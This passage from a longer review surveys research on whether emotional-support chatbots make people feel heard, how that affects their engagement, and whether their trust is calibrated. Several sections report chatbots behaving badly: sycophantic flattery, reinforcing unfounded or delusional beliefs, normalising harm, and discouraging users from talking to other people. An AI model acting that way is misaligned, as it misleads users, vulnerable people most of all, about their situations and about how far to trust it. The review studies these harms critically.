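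*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) examines how people evaluate flattering or overly agreeable AI in everyday tasks. It includes a statement that the model treated the participant's viewpoint respectfully. This is narrower than respect for a person, because a chatbot could treat the woman's opinion of the school with great care and still make the decision about the email for her.

*Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) offers a little evidence from a related field, interviews in which AI suggests or asks follow-up questions. Participants worried that an AI-led interview would feel rigid, because the system moves on to the next question when time is up, whatever the person is saying. The same could happen in a mental health screening. But most of these remarks came from one participant, who thought it disrespectful for an AI to question a human at all.

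None of these studies varied how much say users had while keeping the warmth of the replies the same. The two replies about the email differ in both warmth and say, so researchers would also need a warm reply that drafts the email and a plain one that puts it off. If people rated both warm replies as equally respectful, then either they don't mind losing the decision or the question about respect measures little more than politeness. Asking them whether the chatbot had let them decide would help show which.

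## Whether feeling heard makes people willing to engage

People may engage more with a chatbot that makes them feel heard, which is one practical reason to care whether it does. Engaging can mean trying a chatbot, telling it something private, following its advice or returning to it. Feeling heard might matter much more for some of these than for others. It can't directly explain why someone first tries a chatbot, because at that point they have only their expectations to go on.

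### Which comes first

People who think well of a chatbot tend to use it more. In the seven-country survey, for example, users with higher trust also reported more use. If people who feel heard also use chatbots more, the obvious explanation is that feeling heard brings them back. The woman who wrote about shouting at her son, for instance, would remember on her next bad evening that the reply had addressed her fear of being a bad mother, and she would use the chatbot again.

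Being willing to confide in a chatbot could also make people feel more heard by it. Willing people may read its replies more generously, and they probably tell it more, which gives it more to respond to.

Both explanations can be true. There may also be a common cause, since a person with nobody else to talk to might use a chatbot often and be grateful for any attentive reply. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to control part of the process. They can randomly assign people to different listeners and see whom they want to talk to next time, which tests whether the conversation affects engagement. Or they can give willing and unwilling people equally good replies and see who feels more heard. Shi and colleagues did something close to both in a series of four studies.

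### Choosing a listener

In the first three studies, 1,894 people each recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or with another participant, a stranger. They also rated on a seven-point scale what they expected from each listener. The emotional support score averages their ratings of six statements, including "I will feel heard and validated", so it comes fairly close to measuring how heard people expected to feel.

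The table shows how far apart the average ratings of the two listeners were:

| What people expected | Everyone | People who chose the AI | People who chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Human higher by 0.79 | Human higher by 0.10 | Human higher by 2.24 |
| Freedom from judgement | AI higher by 1.32 | AI higher by 1.93 | No reliable difference |
| Good advice | No reliable difference | AI higher by 0.63 | Human higher by 1.26 |
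| Confidentiality | AI higher by 0.39 | AI higher by 1.04 | Human higher by 0.97 |

Most people chose the AI (75.5%, 69.6% and 63.2% in the three studies). They expected about the same support from it as from a stranger, with much less judgement, but they did not expect to feel more heard. People who chose the human expected far more support from a person than from the AI and weren't worried about being judged.

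Shi and colleagues then estimated how strongly each of these gaps predicted the choice. For each step (apparently one standard deviation) up in the human's lead on emotional support, the odds of choosing the human were 3.25 times as high. For freedom from judgement, they were 2.25 times as high. The odds ratios for advice (1.40) and confidentiality (1.36) were much closer to 1, the value that means no relationship. If someone was evenly torn, a one-step increase in the human's lead on emotional support would raise her chance of choosing the human from 50% to about 76%, and the same increase on freedom from judgement would raise it to about 69%.

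The researchers had promised everyone an anonymous and confidential conversation, so people had little reason to base their choice on confidentiality. Its low figure therefore seems to be weak evidence against the view that trust comes mainly from privacy.

People may also adjust their expectations to fit a choice they have already made. This could have happened in the first study, where participants chose a listener before giving their ratings. Shi and colleagues reversed the order in the next two studies and found the same pattern, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. However, participants' preferences closely matched how often they already shared feelings with AI and with other people in daily life. Many had therefore made this choice before the study, and past conversations could have shaped both what they expected and what they chose.

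Outside an experiment, people may never make such a choice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, question the common assumption that people seek emotional support from AI deliberately. One of the regular users who kept diaries for Volpato and colleagues had moved from practical tasks to emotional support "accidentally". Someone might ask for help with an email to her manager, mention that she dreads sending it, and get a sympathetic reply. She would then feel heard before she had thought of using the chatbot for emotional support, and that feeling could well lead her to start.

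### Judgement from a stranger and from a professional

People in the studies by Shi and colleagues expected less judgement from an AI than from a human, but viewers of the mental health screening videos found an agent more judgemental when they believed it was an AI. One reason is that the human in the videos was a professional, while the human in the studies was a fellow participant they didn't know.

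Another possible explanation is that the people Shi and colleagues studied were about to describe an emotional experience of their own, so they had a reputation to protect, whereas the viewers were only watching. The questions reflected this difference. Shi and colleagues asked whether people would worry about the impression they made and whether they could be honest about their emotions. Both questions concern the fear of being condemned, not hasty conclusions.

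The studies differ in all these ways, so we can't tell which difference matters most. Researchers could test this by offering people who are about to disclose something a choice between an AI and a licensed therapist. If the AI's advantage on judgement disappeared, whether the human is a therapist would explain most of the conflict between the findings. If the advantage remained, being the person who discloses would matter more.

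Much of the fear of human judgement was unfounded. After five minutes with a human listener, people rated that listener 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected. That difference is nearly as large as the original gap between humans and AI, though ratings of the AI also improved by 0.52 points among those who talked to it. Some people may therefore choose a chatbot to avoid judgement that most human listeners would not have made.

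### When people don't get the listener they chose

In the second and third studies, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to an AI or a human partner regardless of which they had chosen, so some got the kind they wanted and others didn't. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. After exclusions, the two studies included 944 people who had described their experience in a five-minute text chat. Of these, 529 chatted with an AI (GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) and 415 with a human.

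People who had chosen the AI and got it gave the highest ratings. On average, they rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher, their own enjoyment 1.09 points higher and their wish to continue 1.15 points higher than people who had chosen the AI but got a human. Their ratings were also higher, by about as much, than those of people who had chosen a human and got one.

Among people who had wanted a human, the AI had no reliable advantage in empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue, but those who got an AI were 0.52 points more satisfied than those who got a human. This difference was reliable only when the researchers pooled the two studies. Among people who had wanted an AI, the AI's advantage in satisfaction was more than twice as large, at 1.22 points. People who had wanted a human but got an AI were also 0.44 points more satisfied than people who had wanted an AI but got a human.

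The AI's replies do not seem to explain this. Shi and colleagues used a language model to score the empathy in each AI partner's messages and found practically no difference between replies to people who had wanted an AI and those who had wanted a human. Such scores could miss a detail that mattered to one person, but the similarity supports the idea that willing people experience equally empathic replies as more empathic.

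Choice itself may not be the reason, though. The researchers could randomise the partner but not the preference, and people who choose an AI probably differ from others in their attitudes to technology and in how often they confide in it. People who asked for a human and got one did not enjoy the conversation more than people who got a human against their wishes, as they should have if getting one's way were enough to improve it. This makes a favourable attitude to AI the likelier explanation. Alternatively, the human listeners may have been a disappointment. People who had chosen a human received 0.69 points less emotional support than they had expected, which could have cancelled out any pleasure at getting their choice.

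People who talked to the AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher afterwards than they had expected, whether they had chosen the AI or a human. Those who had wanted a human ended up thinking about as well of the AI's support as people who chose the AI had at the start. Willingness to talk to an AI seems to make it easier to feel heard, but people can evidently feel heard without it.

### Telling a chatbot more

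People wrote more to the AI than to the human listeners, averaging about 29 words per message compared with 21, in a similar number of exchanges. Kleinert and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction, but the partners' answers in their study were prewritten. In these chats, the AI wrote much longer messages than the human listeners did, and people may match the length of the messages they receive. They can also write more without revealing more about themselves, for example by describing an argument at work in greater detail.

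Almost all of the 21 Americans interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and some had told one about trauma or grief. One woman talked to a chatbot a lot after her father died. It remembered their earlier conversations and told her that her feelings made sense in light of them.

Most interviewees did not think a chatbot could share their feelings or care about them. They counted other things as empathy, such as an accurate grasp of their situation, validation and useful help, and these were enough to encourage them to disclose. One found it easier to open up because the chatbot had no real empathy, since he would feel less embarrassed in front of a computer program. But the woman who had lost her father said she would be less open about her trauma if the chatbot seemed too fake or robotic.

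Expressing sympathy can discourage users from opening up when they want something else. When a chatbot failed at a task and then expressed sympathy for the user's frustration, a few people felt that it was trying to manage their reaction instead of fixing the problem. One said that this made her less open.

Most interviewees took no steps to protect their privacy during these conversations. A few kept to text because they thought talking aloud made it easier to get carried away and reveal too much. Another interviewee would share more with a chatbot presented as empathic because he assumed its makers would prioritize security, but presenting a chatbot that way is very weak evidence that they protect users' data.

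These accounts can't establish that empathy caused the disclosure. The researchers accepted only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, so they couldn't compare them with people who disclose freely to a chatbot that seems cold to them. The interviewees were also explaining their own behaviour from memory. And disclosure may be partly what makes people feel understood. One man felt understood because a chatbot worked out reasons for his feelings that he hadn't mentioned, which a chatbot can do much better once a person has told it a lot.

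People who disclose more to a chatbot don't always become more willing to engage with one. *Alter egos alter engagement* (2025) describes an experiment in which 96 students talked about wellbeing with an animated chatbot. Some answered as themselves. The others thought of a friend or relative who might benefit from the conversation and answered every question as that person would. The students who spoke as someone else wrote more and revealed more thoughts. But those who answered as themselves were less sceptical of the exercise afterwards, and their willingness to engage with AI chatbots increased more.

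Telling a chatbot about someone else's troubles carries little personal risk, so the longer answers are not a sign of greater trust. A student who speaks as her brother also gets sympathy that fits her brother's life, so she has less chance to feel heard herself. That could explain why her willingness rose less, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment did show that a technique can get people to type more without making them keener on the chatbot.

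### Following advice

There is less evidence on whether people who feel heard are more likely to follow a chatbot's advice. In the screening experiments, people who found the agent judgemental were less willing to follow its recommendations, but they only watched the agent and didn't use it themselves. The robotic dog study provides better evidence, because students accepted wrong answers from an attentive but unskilled dog about as often as from a skilled one. However, accepting an answer to a puzzle is much easier than following advice to change how you live.

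The conversation in *Alter egos alter engagement* led students to plan a concrete next step, either for themselves or for the person they were speaking as. Afterwards, both groups reported more readiness and a stronger intention to look after their mental wellbeing. The increase was about the same in each group, so the students who disclosed more were no readier to act. All the students answered straight after the conversation, when it is easiest to have good intentions.

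Two people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* suggest why feeling heard could either help or hinder engagement. One wanted a chatbot to ask what had happened and why he felt as he did before it offered suggestions. He would then think it had put the information together rather than rushed to a solution, which would make its advice more credible to him. The other pointed out that when someone is trying to change, an empathic reply can amount to "you're fine just the way you are". Such a reply might make him feel heard but give him no advice to follow.

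### Choosing again

We would expect feeling heard to matter most when people decide whether to return to a chatbot, since they already know what it is like. Wenger and colleagues found that people often prefer a human even when an AI makes them feel more heard. In three of their four studies, people imagined a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", then read a reply that really came from that source.

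People chose the human deck 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time in these studies. In the second study, they rated AI replies 0.84 points higher on a seven-point scale of feeling heard. In the third, which used human replies selected for quality, AI replies were only 0.21 points higher. Fewer people preferred humans in the study where they described situations from their own lives. There, 48% chose a human most of the time, 26% mostly chose an AI and 26% chose each equally often.

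People made sixteen or twenty choices in a row and preferred humans overall. If feeling heard were the main reason for returning, they should have learned to prefer the AI deck, though an average over all the choices could hide some movement in that direction. Perhaps people wanted something from a human that the ratings of feeling heard didn't capture, such as knowing that a person had thought about them. Or the choice may have mattered little to them, since the situations were imaginary and another card was always available.

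*AI-Generated Empathy* also describes a general preference for human empathy, so it was unusual that most people in the studies by Shi and colleagues chose an AI. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people think more about judgement than a single written reply does. The wording may also have mattered, because Wenger and colleagues asked whom people wanted an empathetic response from, while Shi and colleagues asked whom they wanted to talk to. Many people probably think of empathy as something humans give, so asking about talking is more neutral.

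After the five-minute chats, Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would choose to talk to about their next significant emotional experience. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The researchers assigned partners at random in nearly all cases, so this is good evidence that one conversation can affect whom people want to talk to next. The effect appeared whether people had first chosen an AI or a human.

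The comparison makes it sound as though a chat with an AI won people over to AI. The published group sizes suggest something different:

| Partner in the chat | Had chosen an AI before | Would choose an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking to an AI barely changed the overall share who chose an AI, so any people who switched to AI were nearly balanced by people who switched away from it. Talking to a human moved many people away from AI. The later question offered "a human stranger" instead of another participant, but that change seems unlikely to have made the human more attractive. Without a group that talked to nobody, we can't be sure how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

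People who had wanted an AI but got a human enjoyed the chat less than those who got an AI, yet they were more likely to choose a human next time. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people return to whoever makes them feel most heard. A likely reason for their choice is that the conversation reduced their fear of judgement. If so, a disappointing but harmless conversation can make people more willing to try again by reducing the fear that kept them away.

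### A month of conversations

The fourth study, which Shi and colleagues carried out with OpenAI, followed people for much longer. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. At the start and the end, participants said who they would choose to vent to or talk to about personal issues. They could name both an AI and a human, and this time the human could be a friend or a therapist.

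The share who chose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had been talking about:

| Assigned topic | Chose an AI, start → end | Chose a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

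Daily use alone evidently wasn't enough, since people who kept to impersonal topics hardly changed. The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than a survey of existing users. But people who discuss personal topics also disclose more, get more sympathetic replies, and get used to the idea of taking personal matters to a chatbot. Any of these could have shifted their preferences even if they didn't feel especially heard.

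Preference for AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group as in the personal group, even though emotional support made up only 9.6% of conversations in the open-ended group, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. A few supportive conversations may be enough to raise this preference if people start them when they need them. People instructed to discuss something personal every day could easily end up having conversations they didn't particularly want.

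The groups also differed before any of the conversations, when 31.6% of the personal group chose an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap if the groups were of similar size. One possible reason is that different kinds of people dropped out of each group, since the analysis includes only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. After adjusting for people's initial preferences, Shi and colleagues still found that the personal and open-ended groups moved towards AI more than the non-personal group did, but that adjustment can't fully correct for differences in who dropped out.

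To see what in the conversations might explain the change, Shi and colleagues used language models to identify thirteen kinds of behaviour in the messages. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end, with an odds ratio of 1.98 per standard deviation. For someone who would otherwise have had a 30% chance of choosing an AI, one standard deviation more validation would correspond to a chance of about 46%. Validation is a large part of what makes people feel heard, so the result fits the idea that feeling heard leads to further use.

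However, Shi and colleagues didn't assign people to receive more or less validation. A chatbot can validate feelings only if the user expresses some, and users who did may already have started to like it. The users' own behaviour predicted their later preference about as well as the chatbot's did, with odds ratios of 1.91 for sharing problems and 1.80 for disclosing feelings. Each behaviour was analysed separately, so the figures don't show whether validation would still matter among people who disclosed equally. The analysis adjusted for whether people had chosen an AI at the start, but those who hadn't could still differ a lot in how close they were to choosing one.

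An experiment could settle this by giving everyone the same personal topics and varying only how much the chatbot validated their feelings. It should also record what people do afterwards. The month-long study measured only whom people said they would choose, and a preference for AI on a questionnaire doesn't show that anyone stopped calling a friend. Dependence on the chatbot is a separate outcome of the same trial.

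### Feedback from people who stayed

Research on people who already use a mental health app seems to support a stronger claim. In the news release *AI therapy works best when you feel emotionally close to your chatbot*, Welstead (2025) described a University of Sussex analysis of feedback from 4,000 users of Wysa, a purpose-built tool. Welstead reported that therapy was more successful when users developed emotional intimacy with the AI. Eight days later, Welstead revised the release to say only that people experience positive changes in wellbeing when they develop such intimacy. The later wording is more cautious, but it still suggests that intimacy causes the improvement.

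The researchers describe a loop in which users disclose something personal, then feel grateful, safe and free from judgement. This can lead to more self-confidence and energy, and over time users come to see the app as a friend, companion or therapist. One of the researchers also says that an emotional bond "sparks" disclosure, which puts the bond first. Both can be right in a loop, but user feedback can't show where the loop started or whether improvement came before the bond. Someone who feels better for other reasons may well become fonder of the app they were using at the time.

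Selection bias is a more serious problem. *Evaluating User Feedback for an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled … Mental Health App* (2022) reports that Wysa had more than two million downloads on the Google Play Store and an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. The 4,000 people who gave feedback equal at most about 0.2% of those downloads. Anyone who felt unheard and deleted the app after a day had little reason to leave feedback.

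This can create a relationship between closeness and improvement where none exists. Imagine 1,000 users, half of whom feel close to the app and half of whom improve, with no connection between the two. There are then 250 people in each of the four possible combinations. Suppose 20% of those who both feel close and improve leave feedback, because they have a happy story to tell, and only 4% of everyone else does:

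| | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Felt close and left feedback | 50 | 10 |
| Did not feel close and left feedback | 10 | 10 |

In an invented example where feeling close to the tool has no effect on improvement, 83% of the people who left feedback and felt close improved (50 of 60), compared with 50% of those who left feedback and did not feel close (10 of 20). An analyst who read only the feedback would think that closeness helped. A real relationship may well exist, but more feedback from the same kind of user would not correct this error.

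*Immerse & befriend* (2026) notes that little research has examined how people's relationship with an app's conversational agent affects their engagement. It reports a survey of 348 active users of Betwixt, a mental health app built around an interactive story. The sample again leaves out people who gave up, and because the survey was done only once, it can't show whether respondents felt a bond before they became regular users. Researchers could learn more by asking all new users how heard they felt after their first conversation, then tracking who returned and who never opened the app again.

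## Whether users' trust matches what the tools deserve

A chatbot can make people feel heard and keep them coming back without helping them much. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system's behaviour warrants. The right level depends on the user and on what she relies on the chatbot for. For example, a woman who shouted at her son at dinner may be right to trust a chatbot to help her think about what happened, but wrong to trust it to recognise the start of a serious depression.

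Suppose a chatbot for low mood helps some of its users and leads others to put off treatment they need. A user can then be in one of four positions:

| | The chatbot is good for her | The chatbot is bad for her |
|---|---|---|
| Her trust is high | She confides in it and gets useful help | She confides in it and acts on poor advice |
| Her trust is low | She holds back and misses help that would have worked | She ignores it and looks elsewhere |

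A user's trust is calibrated if it is high in a chatbot that is good for her or low in one that is bad for her. If a company made its chatbot more likeable, users would probably trust it more whether it was good or bad for them, which would help some users and harm others.

Average trust in a chatbot can seem appropriate even when many users are wrong to trust or distrust it. Suppose a chatbot is good for 70 of its 100 users and bad for the other 30. If 70 users trust it, but their trust is unrelated to whether it is good for them, then 49 people trust it and benefit, and 9 rightly stay away. Another 21 trust a chatbot that is bad for them, and 21 distrust one that would have helped. A trust questionnaire can't reveal those 42 mistakes because it doesn't measure how users fared.

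### What feeling heard tells a user

Feeling heard could make users' trust better informed. People often say that they disclose more to a chatbot that seems to understand them. Disclosing more can get them more suitable help, and it also lets them see how the chatbot responds to what they disclose. A user who mentions her insomnia but not that she has started drinking can't find out how well the chatbot would have dealt with the drinking.

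But feeling heard is weak evidence of competence. A reply that names her fear correctly shows that the model identified the fear in her message, but this is little evidence that its advice about sleeping pills is right. People may not distinguish feeling heard from competence, as the experiment with the robotic dog suggested.

In the chat transcripts that Volpato and colleagues collected from regular users, general-purpose assistants wrote to everyone in much the same personalised, positive and persuasive way. The researchers think this language helped to build trust and made people less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine trained to converse. If this interpretation of 24 people's chats is right, users could mistake validation for competence. The researchers also cite work by Anthropic in which people who sought emotional support from Claude grew more positive over the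 conversation, while Claude rarely challenged them except for safety reasons. Their mood may have improved because Claude helped, or just because they enjoyed not being contradicted.

Using a chatbot more doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken impression of it. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. Five days is hardly long enough to learn whether relationship advice works, so familiarity probably explains some of the effect of repeated use.

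### The Therabot trial

The most favourable evidence comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, a purpose-built tool. Heinz and colleagues published the trial in 2025, with 210 American adults who had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 people Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* is an independent review of the trial.

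The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which a fall of 5 points or more counts as clinically meaningful:

| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After eight weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Anxiety also improved more with Therabot (*d* = 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight), as did concerns about weight (0.82 and 0.63).

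In the first four weeks, people on the waiting list improved 43% as much as Therabot's users. Users who credited the chatbot with all of their improvement would therefore have overestimated its effect, and they could not have known this from their own experience.

The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that participants used Therabot a lot. They averaged 260 messages and a little over six hours across 24 days of use, or about 15 minutes on each of those days. Their average score for therapeutic alliance was 3.59, similar to the scores patients give therapists in ordinary outpatient psychotherapy. On a seven-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 5.30 and Therabot's similarity to a real therapist at 4.90.

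*First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), a news release from Dartmouth, which built Therabot, reports that participants said they could trust the chatbot to a degree comparable to working with a professional. However, no group in the trial saw a therapist, so the comparison relies on scores from patients in other research, who may have had different problems and expectations.

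A waiting list shows roughly what would have happened with time alone. It can't separate the effect of what Therabot wrote from the effects of the daily prompts, the hours people spent thinking about their problems, or their hope of getting better, and everyone knew which group they were in. Other research suggests that the choice of comparison matters. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of studies with university students, found that chatbots reduced depression (*g* = −0.41) and anxiety (−0.44) more than no treatment or minimal treatment did. Compared with another conversational program, the estimate for depression was 0.17, slightly in favour of the other program. That estimate came from only two comparisons, and its plausible range ran from −0.58 to 0.91, so the chatbot could have been clearly better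 or clearly worse.

Therabot's effect on anxiety is also unusually large. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined eight studies of anxiety and found practically no effect (*d* = −0.03), though it found an effect of −0.40 across ten studies of depression. Many of the chatbots in such reviews are probably less capable than Therabot. A fairer trial would compare a therapy chatbot with a general-purpose assistant. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared one with ChatGPT and a control group, but many participants dropped out, and the trial probably had too few people to detect small differences.

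The Therabot trial also cannot show that the alliance caused the improvement. Only people who had the tool could rate it, and those who got better had reason to rate it highly.

Staff also read Therabot's replies after the app had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The participants were therefore trusting a chatbot that staff monitored, whereas someone who places the same trust in a general-purpose assistant usually has nobody checking its replies.

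### Advice that people follow

Trust in AI advice was high in a larger trial, but there was much less evidence that the advice helped. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), asked everyone whether they had followed the advice.

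In the groups that discussed personal problems, 75.6% reported following the model's advice. The rate was 77.7% when the model had personal information about them and 73.6% when it didn't. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite the trial for a figure of "up to 79%", slightly above both of these rates. In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following advice, so much of the high rate has little to do with confiding a problem.

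People were about as likely to follow advice with high stakes as advice with low stakes. Luettgau and colleagues see this as possible miscalibration. Whether it is depends on what a mistake would cost. If advice has a probability *p* of being right, brings a benefit *B* when it is right and does harm *H* when it is wrong, following it makes sense when:

*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, advice has to be right more than half the time to be worth following. If the harm is four times as large as the benefit, it has to be right more than 80% of the time. Higher stakes raise the required accuracy only when they increase the harm more than the benefit. The trial's data can't be used to check whether they did, because its score for stakes combined how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. Hardly any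 advice fell into the highest-stakes category.

The advice was also mostly safe to trust. Reviewers judged that 0.09% of the model's messages might contain harmful advice, and an automatic filter replaced these before any participant saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message.

They didn't gain much from it, though. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, there was no detectable difference in wellbeing between them. The advice may still have been useful, since the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison, and career advice may take longer than three weeks to help.

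People who followed the advice felt better afterwards than those who didn't, and they rated the advice about one point higher on a five-point scale. The same was true in the hobby group. Perhaps following any sensible suggestion helps, or perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. A user who feels better after following a chatbot's advice may naturally trust it more, but she would probably have felt much the same after chatting about a hobby.

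### Dependence after a month

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, looked for harm in the 28-day ChatGPT trial that Shi and colleagues also analysed. Emotional dependence was low at the start, at 1.45 on a 1-to-5 scale that covers feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it. After adjustment for starting levels, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were more dependent, lonelier and less sociable at the end. In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent.

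The researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. They did randomise the topic, and people assigned personal topics ended up slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. That comparison adjusts for time spent, which the assigned topic affected (5.1 minutes a day for personal topics and 6.0 for open-ended ones), so it is not purely a comparison of random groups. Still, it fits poorly with the idea that confiding in a chatbot leads directly to dependence. The personal group had shifted further towards preferring AI as a listener, so people can evidently prefer to confide in a chatbot without feeling that they need it.

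At the same level of use, participants who used a voice version with more emotional intonation and content were less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

Dependence is different from misplaced trust, but it can make misplaced trust harder to correct. Some groups in the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues seemed to use chatbots without trusting them much. A dependent user might likewise keep going back to a chatbot after realising that it gives her bad advice.

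### Excessive agreement and people at risk

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users more than the facts justify. Sycophancy is the most obvious way that feeling heard can mislead users. If the woman writes that her son was impossible at dinner and the chatbot agrees that anyone would have shouted, she may feel understood and see less reason to apologise. *Tailored to you* reviews experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act generously in a conflict, and longer exposure affected how satisfied they were with their social lives. The chatbots' advice was also more sycophantic than advice from ordinary people.

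The same review includes some evidence that people are not so easily influenced. When researchers weakened an AI's reasons for its moral advice, fewer people adopted the advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the model's overall sycophancy was unrelated to whether people followed its advice, but an exploratory analysis found that they followed it more often when the model had flattered them.

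Developers can reduce some of this through the model's instructions. In a 119-person pilot for *Tailored to you*, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. They changed its instructions and checked that the problem was gone before starting the main study.

Agreeing with users is most dangerous when their beliefs are false or they are at risk. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite 2025 research in which models reinforced delusional thinking and showed stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. Models have changed since then, and every model Nepal and colleagues tested recommended outside help. But the simulated user in their test stated suicidal thoughts outright, which makes the risk easy to recognise.

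Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, review tests in which models agreed with experts about very high and very low suicide risk but diverged from them on the levels in between. Many tests use only a single message, so they miss harm that builds up over a conversation. No test has yet been shown to predict what happens to real users at high risk.

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found the same tension between validation and delusion in Reddit discussions of AI companions. Other users sometimes challenged a poster's reliance on a chatbot and sometimes endorsed it. Someone who confides only in a chatbot gets neither reaction, so they have one less way to find out that their trust is misplaced.

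### Eight professionals

Mental health professionals may be better than users at judging how much trust a chatbot deserves. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) asked eight of them to try Wysa and the companion app Replika. Each acted out a problem typical of their work, such as domestic violence or a child being bullied, usually for 10 to 15 minutes per chatbot. Their scores on the Trust in Automation scale afterwards were medium to low for both chatbots. In interviews, they worried about harmful replies, generic care and users becoming dependent.

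The group was two trainee psychotherapists, two assistant psychologists, two crisis line volunteers, a social worker and a social care worker, with an average of 1.9 years' experience. Moylan and Doherty recruited them through social media and personal contacts in the summer of 2023, before most of today's models existed.

Eight people are enough to find problems that a developer has missed, but too few to show what professionals in general think or that Wysa and Replika deserve equal trust. The statistical comparison of the two chatbots seems to include only seven people, judging by its degrees of freedom. With so few, the average difference would need to be about 0.9 standard deviations of the individual differences to be significant, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

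Low scores from experts also don't prove that users trust these chatbots too much. To show that, researchers would have to compare experts' and users' trust with what happened to the users.

### What people at higher risk gain and lack

The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues is more informative because its respondents had the most at stake. All 202 were American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support in the past year. In that year, 51.5% had suicidal thoughts. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

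Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden or worry someone (62.4%), followed by fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53.0%). Only 30.7% mentioned the cost of professional help. Three-quarters said the conversations often or very often helped, and 3% said they were often harmful. Help with organising thoughts had one of the clearest links with good outcomes. Among the 98 people who answered the relevant question, those who got more of this help were more likely to have put off acting on an urge to harm themselves (*r* = .39).

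People with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits, but those with suicidal thoughts reported more reliance on AI (*d* = 0.47), more destabilising experiences (0.42) and more exposure to harmful behaviour by the chatbot (0.57). Varadarajan and colleagues counted three kinds of harmful behaviour: treating something harmful as normal, discouraging people from talking to others, and reinforcing an unfounded belief. Of the whole sample, 54% had experienced at least one of these, as had 19 of the 21 people who had recently stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

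Two users can therefore be equally satisfied with a chatbot that is much less safe for one of them. The survey doesn't show why. People in more distress may bring up subjects that models handle badly, or they may remember bad replies better. Heavy use is an unlikely explanation, because how often people used AI for support was unrelated to their exposure to harmful behaviour.

Conversations with the tools often lacked continuity and disagreement. Of the participants, 81.2% had received generic or repetitive replies and 73.8% had encountered sycophancy. Both were linked to worse outcomes (*r* = .37 and .39). One participant wrote that ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it and that they then felt worse. Of the 107 people who considered it very important to stay safe from urges to harm themselves, 61% said AI often helped them do so.

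These people recognised sycophancy and disliked it, which suggests that users can correct their trust to some extent. But the survey could count only the sycophancy they noticed. Someone who still believes a chatbot that wrongly agreed with her about a quarrel would have reported a helpful conversation.

### Stated limits, reminders and referrals

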